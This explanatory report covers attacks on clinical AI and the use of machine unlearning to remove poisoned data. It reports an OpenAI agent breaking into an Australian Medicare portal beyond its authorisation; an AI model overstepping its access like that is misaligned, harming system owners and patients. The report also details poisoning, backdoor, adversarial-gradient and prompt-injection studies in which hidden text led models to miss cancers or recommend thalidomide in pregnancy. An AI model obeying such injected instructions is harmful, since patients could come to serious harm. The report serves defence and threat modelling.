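# Attacks on medical AI and the removal of poisoned training data

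## How clinical AI is trained, attacked and corrected

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in past patient data and applies them to new patients, for instance to read a scan, estimate a risk or summarise a record. Because it depends on data, people can attack it through data. An attacker who can change the training records can plant errors in the finished model. An attacker who controls only the images or text that the model later receives can still mislead it, and one who can only ask it questions may find out whose records it was trained on. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Researchers developed it mainly to honour deletion requests. Developers who discover poisoned records in a training set may also want to use it, but they need to know whether it repairs the model and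 whether it creates new weaknesses.

### Three kinds of clinical model

Image classifiers take a picture and return a probability for each finding on a fixed list. *CheXpert* (2019) provides a large public training set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations, including pneumonia and "no finding". A program extracted most of these labels from radiologists' written reports. Developers often do this because radiologists' time is expensive, as *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) explains. A false label can therefore enter training without an expert checking it against the image. Developers also often start with a network that someone else has trained. *CheXtransfer* (2021) took 16 networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and adjusted all their parameters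 on the Stanford X-rays in a second round of training called fine-tuning.

Risk models use laboratory values, diagnoses and other entries in health records to estimate the probability of an event such as deterioration, hospitalisation or death. Some are simple, such as logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the entries into a probability, and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, that the apparent advantage of machine learning over logistic regression often shrinks once a comparison accounts for sample size and bias. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) describe larger models that process a patient's history as a sequence of standard codes for diagnoses, procedures, medications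 and tests, with markers for the time between them, and that can generate a plausible continuation.

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text. A hospital or vendor then adapts it for medical use by fine-tuning, by writing instructions into the prompt, or by retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents and answers from them. Baydili and colleagues give the example of PEACH, a chatbot for care around surgery that draws on 35 institutional protocols.

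Training does not always end when a hospital starts to use a model. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes several routine changes: recalibration (rescaling the probabilities to match observed rates), further fine-tuning, replacement of whole models and changes to the documents behind a retrieval system. The hospital may see only part of what a vendor changes. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together by sharing model updates but not patient records, adds more contributors. Each round that takes in new data can also let in bad records.

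### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. Training sets these numbers in small steps, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, outline. The program gives every parameter a starting value, either random or inherited from an earlier model. It draws a small batch of labelled examples, runs them through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. Then it computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

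wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, Bₜ)

Here wₜ is the set of all parameters after t steps, Bₜ is the current batch, g is the gradient of the loss on that batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. *Interpreting Chest X-rays via CNNs that Exploit Hierarchical Disease Dependencies* (2020) trained networks to report the 14 Stanford observations, using batches of 32 images, an initial η of 0.0001 and 50,000 training steps.

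If η stays constant, the parameters after n steps are

wₙ = w₀ − η · [g(w₀, B₀) + g(w₁, B₁) + … + g(wₙ₋₁, Bₙ₋₁)]

Subtracting the updates from the batches that contained a record doesn't remove all of the record's influence on the model. Each gradient depends on the parameters at that moment, which depend on every earlier batch. A record in the 21st batch therefore changes the starting point for the 22nd, and through it every later update. Bourtoule and colleagues add that batches come in random order and that parallel computation can make training non-deterministic, so nobody can directly determine what one record contributed.

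Deleting a record from the hospital's database does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. Porter and colleagues point out that retrieval systems are a partial exception, because removing the document eliminates most of its influence, although prompt histories, retrieval logs and any fine-tuning on the same material may preserve some of it.

In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured how often a patient's records leave a detectable effect on a model's predictions. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and for every patient compared the models trained on that person's earlier records with the models that lacked them. On tabular health records, a random forest's predictions differed detectably between the two groups for 93.53% of the training records and for 2.25% of the same patients' later records, which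 no model had trained on. For logistic regression, the figures were 0.77% and 0.04%. Random forests do not train by gradient steps, so the problem is not limited to models that the formula above describes.

Most of the shifts were small, though a few across the study's four datasets exceeded 70 percentage points. They were usually towards the patient's earlier state of health. In simulated use, models were more likely to miss a new disease in a patient whose earlier records they had trained on. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest, and the simulation did not include the clinician who would review the output.

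### Where attacks enter

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by whether they occur during training or deployment, and by whether the attacker aims to disrupt the service, force wrong outputs or extract private information.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One form is the backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is in the input. Ordinary testing easily misses it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) studied backdoors in a model that detects pneumonia on chest radiographs. The attacker in the study could insert a trigger into 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images and change their labels, but had no access to the network's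 design or the training procedure. The images measured only 28 by 28 pixels, so the study is better evidence of how such an attack works than of how well it would work against a hospital system.

*Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, describes a backdoor attack as successful when the model classifies clean images correctly but gives images containing the trigger the attacker's label, for example more than 90% of the time. That percentage is the attack success rate, the share of targeted or trigger-bearing inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A test set without triggers won't reveal the backdoor. However, according to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

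Other attackers alter the inputs to a finished model instead of interfering with its training. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as an X-ray with a change too subtle for a radiologist to notice. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* warns that changing a single pixel can be enough to steer a network's output, and that competing interests within healthcare are likely to produce people who try. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a referral letter, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Neither attack changes the model's parameters or leaves a poisoned training record to remove, so unlearning is not the right remedy.

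Inference attacks try to reveal information about the patients whose records trained a model. A membership inference attack tests whether a given person's record was in the training data. As *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains, the attack exploits the fact that a model that has fitted its training data too closely tends to answer more confidently on those records than on new ones. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) ran such attacks on Llemr, a language model that answers questions about health records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that were not in it. Membership alone can be sensitive information. For example, if a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns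 that person's diagnosis.

A model can correctly guess a patient's condition without leaking training data. In an example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a model should suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. Suspecting it in a 36-year-old with hypertension and knee pain would be a leak if the model did so only because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

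### What unlearning has to achieve

The forget set contains the training records whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains the rest. The reference point for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch, with the same procedure, on the retain set alone. Because two training runs on the same data can produce different parameters, Bourtoule and colleagues require that models produced by training and then unlearning have the same distribution as models trained without the forget set.

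Exact unlearning meets that condition. Full retraining does so by construction, but Porter and colleagues estimate that it takes days or weeks of computing for large models. Approximate unlearning uses updates that require less computing to approximate the retrained model's behaviour, without guaranteeing a match. Certified unlearning adds a proven bound on how far the result can differ from a retrained model.

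One reason to unlearn is that a patient withdraws. The records are genuine, the forget set is fully known, and unlearning succeeds if nothing about the patient remains in the model. A membership inference attack can help check this. *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* also requires that the model stay accurate on the remaining records and on future patients, and that its predictions not become more discriminatory between groups. Accuracy usually falls somewhat because the removed records were sound evidence.

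For a developer repairing a corrupted model, the test is instead whether the harmful behaviour stops. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* how this changes the requirements for unlearning. The poisoned records need no privacy protection, so a trace of them may stay in the parameters if it does no harm. Accuracy on the affected inputs should rise. Most importantly, the forget set is probably incomplete because the developer doesn't know which records the attacker poisoned, and any that go undetected remain in the retain set.

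Goel and colleagues tested this by adding a small white patch to 1% of a set of everyday photographs, changing their labels, and revealing only some of the altered images to each correction method. When less than 80% of the altered images were revealed, retraining without them did not improve the model's performance on images with the patch. Retraining also performed poorly on lymph-node pathology images until developers knew most of the altered images. One approximate method removed the backdoor from the photograph classifier with only a tenth of the altered images revealed, but it reduced accuracy on unaffected images by about nine percentage points. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also concludes that a retrained model is not a gold standard for repair when manipulated data may remain in the data kept for training.

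Bourtoule and colleagues called their privacy guarantee "far stricter than what would be needed for poisoning". That is true for records listed for removal, since a repair can tolerate harmless traces of them, but the guarantee does not help with poisoned records missing from the list. Removal is also not always the right repair. When the images are sound and only the labels are wrong, Porter and colleagues suggest relabelling, followed by retraining or unlearning if the model has already learned from the errors.

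### The worked case (invented)

In this invented example, twenty hospitals each contribute 10,000 chest X-rays to a training set of 200,000. At one hospital, someone has added a small mark to 300 images and labeled them "no finding", although the lungs show disease. The trained model performs well on ordinary X-rays but misses disease when the mark is present.

The poisoned images make up 0.15% of the training set and 3% of that hospital's share. With batches of 32, one pass through the data takes 6,250 steps. If the order is random, the first poisoned image appears on average in about the 21st batch, and all parameter values from then on depend on it.

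| Training set | Images | Poisoned images among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200,000 | 300 |
| Retrained after a search that finds all the poison | 199,700 | 0 |
| Retrained after a search that finds 240 poisoned images | 199,760 | 60 |
| Retrained without the affected hospital | 190,000 | 0 |

Dropping the whole hospital is the cautious choice, provided that all the poison came from there. It discards 9,700 sound images, nearly 5% of the clean data, including anything particular to that hospital's patients and scanners. Removing only the 240 poisoned images found by a search keeps those sound images but leaves 60 poisoned ones, about 0.03% of the retain set. A model retrained on that set would be a perfect reference for the removal of the 240, but it might still miss disease whenever the mark appears. Goel and colleagues found similar trends when they poisoned as little as 0.2%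 of their training data. They used different images and networks, so their 80% figure cannot predict the result here, but it is a reason to test this model for the backdoor after retraining.

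## Working out who could attack a clinical model

Before testing or repairing a clinical model, its developer needs a threat model, a written account of who could attack the system, how they could reach it and what they could achieve. In the worked case, someone at one hospital added a mark to 300 X-rays. A threat model would show which staff could have changed both the images and their labels, and so where to look first, but it would not identify the person who did it.

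### Tracing a path from access to harm

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) set out a method for finding how a hospital assistant built on a language model could be attacked. They first map the system's components: the web application, the health-record platform, the program that decides which tool to call, outside resources such as translators, and the language model. They then mark the eight boundaries between these components and treat every flow of data across a boundary as a possible route of attack.

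The researchers next choose three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and making the system unavailable. For each goal, they separate what the attacker must already have (the precondition) from the attack itself (the execution) and the harm that follows (the impact). In their simplest example, an attacker who wants to leak records must first control the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's messages, and can then inject instructions. Stronger log-ins make the precondition harder to meet, filters on prompts hinder the execution, and limits on which records the assistant can open reduce the impact.

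The same reasoning applies to an image classifier. In the worked example, the attacker had to change labels as well as images. If a program takes the labels from radiologists' reports, changing an image in the archive does not change its label, so fewer people can change both. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also get the mark onto a new patient's X-ray.

A developer can ask the same questions about every point where data or instructions enter. Some of these points are new, because hospitals have begun to use AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dragon Copilot, which also produces referral letters and updates to the health record.

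| Entry point | Who could use it | What they could gain | How an attack might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image archive | Radiology technicians, administrators, intruders | Missed findings in chosen patients | Misses cluster in one patient group or at one site |
| Health record | Documentation staff, data analysts, research coordinators | Wrong risk estimates | Entries match no visit or test |
| AI scribe | Clinicians, and patients through what they say | False histories that later models learn from | Unrelated patients tell very similar stories |
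| Clinician feedback | Anyone who can rate or correct outputs | Advice that favours one product | Recommendations shift after an update |
| Partner hospitals | Staff at any partner | Failures at every participating hospital | Errors begin after one partner's data arrive |
| Web text | Anyone who can publish a page | False medical claims in a model's answers | Answers repeat a claim that no guideline contains |
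| Vendor models | Vendor staff, or intruders at the vendor | Failures at many hospitals at once | Hospitals with little else in common see the same error |

### The archive insider and the compromised vendor

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks. The typical attacker is an insider such as a radiology technician, a pathology worker or a research coordinator. This person can add data as part of the job and knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses, but has no access to its code or the computers that train it. Possible motives are harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging the hospital, undermining a rival, ideology and personal gain.

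In one scenario, an insider has access to the image archive of a hospital that regularly retrains a pneumonia detector on new images. The insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million. Abtahi and colleagues infer from laboratory studies that a few hundred are enough. The retrained model then misses pneumonia in patients from one demographic group. Because membership of the group acts as the trigger, the attacker doesn't have to alter any images once the model is in use. The errors also resemble disparities that hospitals already know about, so staff may attribute them to bias rather than sabotage.

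In another scenario, a rogue employee, a competitor or a state's hackers insert 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while a company trains a general medical model. Between 50 and 200 institutions then license the model and fine-tune it for local use, but the backdoor survives. Each hospital sees only its own share of the errors, contracts restrict what it may inspect, and the vendor has commercial reasons to deny a problem. Abtahi and colleagues cite as a precedent the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's product and so reached thousands of its customers. The attack shows that capable attackers do go through suppliers, but it involved planting malicious code in ordinary software, which is different from teaching a model a hidden behaviour.

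For each scenario, Abtahi and colleagues estimate how long the attack would go unnoticed and rate their confidence in the scenario.

| Scenario | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insider poisons an image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Insider gives biased feedback to a clinical language model | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Insider gives false feedback to an operating-room scheduler | 3–6 months | Medium |
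| One hospital poisons a model trained by federated learning | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Recruited patients tell scripted histories to an AI scribe | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Insider alters past organ-transplant records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Insider alters past records of crisis triage | Over 1 year | Low |
| Attacker poisons a vendor's model | Over 1 year | Medium |

These delays are expert judgements, and nobody has measured them in a hospital. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a general estimate of 6 to 24 months for a backdoored system. None of the scenarios has a "high" confidence rating, which Abtahi and colleagues reserve for scenarios that health care studies directly support. The table is useful for comparing attacks, but a hospital should not use it to conclude that a model is safe because enough time has passed.

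### The record of real events

Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are not documented incidents. They describe no deliberate poisoning of a clinical model in use, and the experiments they rely on took place under laboratory conditions.

There is more evidence about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 966 medical devices from 117 vendors that found 993 vulnerabilities, 741 of them in health IT applications. Methods for exploiting 160 of the vulnerabilities were publicly available. Mitra and colleagues had also examined 15 devices that use machine learning and judged 11 of them open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds wrong measurements or images to a working model. For MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer, they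 list the image archive server as a possible entry point. They also read the summaries that manufacturers file with the US Food and Drug Administration. For over 65% of the devices, the manufacturers either did not say how they had assessed security or used methods that Mitra and colleagues consider inadequate.

These figures show opportunities for attack, not how often attacks happen. The injection findings concern inputs to a model that has already been trained. A weakness in an archive server helps an attacker poison a model only if a developer later trains on the images stored there.

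In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to health systems. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions to carry out a multi-step task. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the best-documented case from messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

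OpenAI's security team reviewed past agent activity and had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and agency staff first saw the message the next day. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

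OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or credentials, but ICT&health's *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden* reports that the agent did retrieve some credentials. The article adds that the portal had no connection to claims or individual patients' data. The test file is the most important detail for poisoning because it shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. None of these accounts reports any change to health data.

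TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI's agents also found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in the state of Victoria and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey statistics. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, traced attempts by agents to break into data services at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. ICT&health notes that Transluce found no evidence that the attempts succeeded, but that its data were incomplete.

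An earlier case in Canada did expose patient information. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports that an AI meeting assistant joined a 2024 meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. The assistant transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Bettelheim also cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

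These reports belong in a threat model even though none of them describes a poisoned model or a person who set out to harm patients. They show that something with no hostile motive can put a system at risk. A developer who listed only people with a reason to attack would have missed an agent looking for figures on drug spending.

### What a lack of known cases shows

How much the absence of known poisoning cases should reassure a hospital depends on how likely such an attack is to become public. Suppose that k attacks have taken place, and that each has an independent chance d of becoming public. The probability that none has done so is

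(1 − d)ᵏ

If there had been ten attacks and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none would be about 0.1%. If each had a 10% chance, that probability would be about 35%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence that none happened when detection is poor.

Detection is probably poor. A poisoned model's mistakes can look like ordinary mistakes, and privacy rules can make it harder to compare cases across hospitals. Access records may also have gaps. PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* reports that Epic, a supplier of health-record software, found that some configurations of its MyChart product could let someone view patient records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach by reviewing its own agents' activity.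 When a hospital insider poisons an archive, there is no such company to discover and report the attack.

Reporting is also incomplete. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose breaches by their agents. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Australia's government said in November it would make immediate reporting compulsory. That should improve the record of incidents involving agents, but would do little to uncover poisoning by hospital staff.

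Some poisoning attacks may go undetected, but poisoning may also be rare because other crimes pay better. Cyprus Mail lists two large thefts of Australian health data, from the insurer Medibank in 2022 (about 9.7 million people) and the prescription service MediSecure in 2024 (about 12.9 million). A thief can try to sell stolen records at once, but someone who poisons records must wait for a developer to train on them and hope that the backdoor works. The available evidence does not show whether attacks are rare or rarely noticed. Without a reliable count of past attacks, a developer has to rank entry points by what an attacker could do at each one.

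### Ranking the entry points in the worked case

Suppose the developer of the invented X-ray model started from a network trained by a vendor and occasionally retrains it using clinicians' corrections. The model reads only images, so web text is not a route of attack. AI scribes matter only if they help draft the reports that the labels come from.

Each entry point gets a score from 1 to 3 for access, effect and difficulty of detection, with 3 the most worrying. A 3 for access means many staff at all 20 hospitals could use the entry point. A 3 for effect means the harm could spread to other models. A 3 for difficulty of detection means ordinary testing would miss the attack and the developer has no clean original for comparison.

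| Entry point | Access | Effect | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels at one hospital | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Vendor's starting network | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Clinicians' corrections | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Developer's combined training set | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New X-rays on their way to the model | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The hospital ranks first among the places where someone could tamper with the data, because an insider there can alter an image before the developer receives it. The two copies would then match, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the change. Tampering with the combined training set would be easier to find, since the developer could compare it with the hospitals' files. Many clinicians can submit corrections, but each submits only a few, under their own name.

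Multiplying scores like this is crude, and a one-point change can reverse the order. If the developer had downloaded the starting network from a public site where anyone can upload models, its access score would rise to at least 2 and its product to at least 18. The hospitals can lower their own score by ensuring that nobody can alter both images and labels. An insider would then need an accomplice, so the access score would fall to 1 and the product to 6, and the vendor's network would become the first thing to test.

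## Testing a model against altered images and hidden instructions

In the worked case, someone who could alter new X-rays before they reached the model could cause missed diagnoses without changing the training data. The developer therefore has to test the finished model with altered X-rays and understand how an attacker would choose the alterations.

### How small changes add up

During training, the gradient shows how to change the parameters so that the loss falls. To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each pixel changed. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss:

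x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down.

The iterated version, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ))]

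The symbol Π stands for a correction that keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. This attack is usually stronger because a network's gradient changes as the image changes.

A linear classifier shows why tiny steps can be enough. Take an invented one that reads X-rays of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the 10,000 results and a constant to get a score s, and converts s into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose that every weight is either +0.0002 or −0.0002, and that a patient with pneumonia scores 2, which gives a probability of 88%. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by two levels and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by two levels. One such change lowers the score by only 0.0004, but together they lower it by

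10,000 × 0.0002 × 2 = 4

The score falls to −2 and the probability to 12%, although no pixel has changed by as much as 1% of the brightness range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically change the score by 0.0004 × √10,000 = 0.04 and the probability by less than half a percentage point. A model that performs well on images with random noise may therefore still fail against a deliberate attack.

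*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* gives an example with real data, a logistic regression that used 30 measurements of breast tissue to separate malignant from benign samples. Its AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was over 0.99. One gradient step with ε = 0.15 lowered the AUROC by 0.996, so the model ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The AUROC of a similar model that predicts death in intensive care fell by only 0.233 when ε was 0.05. The paper attributes the difference to the scale of the inputs, so a tester who reports ε must also report its units.

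### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the exact gradient. Vendor staff have these parameters, and anyone can download them if the model is open. Attackers without them can use a surrogate, a different model that does a similar job. They calculate the alteration on the surrogate and then give the altered image to the target model. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features.

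Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, point out that an attacker can also build a surrogate by sending a model many queries and imitating its answers. Query limits make this harder, but they do not help if a suitable surrogate is already public. In some attacks, the attacker needs no surrogate and instead changes an input step by step, checking only whether the model's label changes.

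### Tests on medical images

According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents*, Finlayson and colleagues (2019) were the first to document such attacks systematically across several areas of medicine, including radiology and clinical risk models. Insurance fraud is one possible motive. In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues extended the work to pathology slides and found that convolutional networks, an older design for image models, were much easier to mislead than newer vision transformers.

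An attacker can also change what an image visibly shows. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues used software to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them, and the altered scans misled radiologists too. Review by a clinician is a weaker safeguard against such changes than against an adversarial example, which leaves the disease visible.

Many recent tests concern vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) used about 89,000 pairs of medical images and questions and held back 17,662 for testing. They applied the iterated attack to the test images.

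| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, a medical model | 68.75% | 54.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after medical fine-tuning | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after fine-tuning on attacked images | 92.77% | 82.27% |

The medically fine-tuned model performed best on unaltered images and worst under attack, so a developer who compared these models only on unaltered images would have picked the most vulnerable one. On X-rays alone, attacks reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 92.16% to 23.52%.

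In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks transfer to models whose parameters are secret. They used four public image models to calculate the alterations, then tested the altered images on six vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 1,000 images included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and skin photographs. They changed only the background, outside the region that mattered for the diagnosis, and by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

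The attack scored 0.43 against the open model Qwen2.5-VL with a limit of 4 levels, and 0.74 with a limit of 16. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 0.33 and 0.48. A language model judge assigned these scores, so they are not error rates. Ghosh and colleagues also state that their attack nearly doubled the best earlier result on GPT-5, scoring 0.408 against 0.225 on a measure that also rises when the attack is harder to see. However, their table lists an earlier attack at 0.33. The evidence that attacks transfer to commercial models is stronger than the evidence about how often they would cause a wrong diagnosis.

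When developers run their own tests, they should count missed disease separately from overall accuracy. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is right about 85 of 100 patients but finds only five of the ten who are ill. An attack that made the classifier miss those five too would lower its accuracy only to 80%.

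### Instructions hidden in images and text

A language model receives the user's question, the hospital's instructions and the patient's documents as one stream of input, and it cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which requires only a way to place text where the model will read it, not gradients or a surrogate model.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and pathology. They instructed the models to overlook the cancer, placing the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in an earlier image. In some versions, the text in the image was too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

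| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The miss rate rose by an average of 61 percentage points on pathology slides and 32 on ultrasound images, but three patients per image type are too few to rank the types reliably. Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms.

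Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested for both kinds of error. They gave four models 100 video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a surgical sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when a false message stayed on screen throughout the clip. It fell to 71% when the message appeared only near the start. On ten clips without bleeding, a false report of bleeding reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%. Text styled as device information misled OpenAI's o4-mini-high as often as an obvious overlay did.

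The same weakness affects written advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Half contained an injection and half were controls. In one of the 12 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. In some scenarios, the injected text cited invented studies or guidelines. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 controls (3.7%). In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

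Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three larger models. The attack succeeded all five times against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%. Lee and colleagues also note that later updates may change how vulnerable a model is.

In this second experiment, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could instead replace the model's reply on the patient's screen. Injection adds more danger when the attacker controls only something the model reads, such as a referral letter or an image from an outside clinic. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals often receive such images on discs or through servers that vary in how well they are protected.

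### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered images by including them in its training. At each step, the program first looks for the alteration δ, within the limit ε, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters w to lower the loss on that altered image. The aim is to find

min over w of the average of [max over δ of L(w, x + δ)]

In Pramana and colleagues' experiment, this raised accuracy under attack from 26.07% to 82.27% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than three percentage points. A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning before answering reached 84.45% under attack. However, they tested the model only against the kind of attack it had trained on. Gerhart and Iyangar report greater drawbacks in a study of skin lesions. Attack success fell by 58%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 12% and training took about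 1.8 times as long. Their paper gives no perturbation sizes and mixes poisoned training images with altered inputs, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead of a test result. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no alteration smaller than the radius

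R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R measures the overall size of the alteration, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.32, so the guarantee covers changes with an overall size below 0.32. The two-level attack on the linear classifier has an overall size of √10,000 × 2/255 = 0.78. To cover it, the most common answer would have to win on more than 99.9% of the noisy copies, or the noise would have to be stronger. Pramana and colleagues say this kind of certification takes a lot of computation for large models, and noise can hide the details a diagnosis depends on. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), models fine-tuned to locate structures in medical images lost about 33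 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added noise, and about as much when they added compression artefacts.

Defences that clean an image before the model reads it have the same drawback, and they remove only part of the threat. After noise and compression defences were applied, the attack by Ghosh and colleagues still scored about 0.51 against Qwen2.5-VL, down from 0.75.

A digital signature leaves the image unchanged. If the scanner signs each file, the hospital can detect any later alteration, whether it is an adversarial example, a hidden instruction or an added tumour. The signature does not help if the attacker controls the scanner, and it stops matching when staff resize or compress the file for legitimate reasons.

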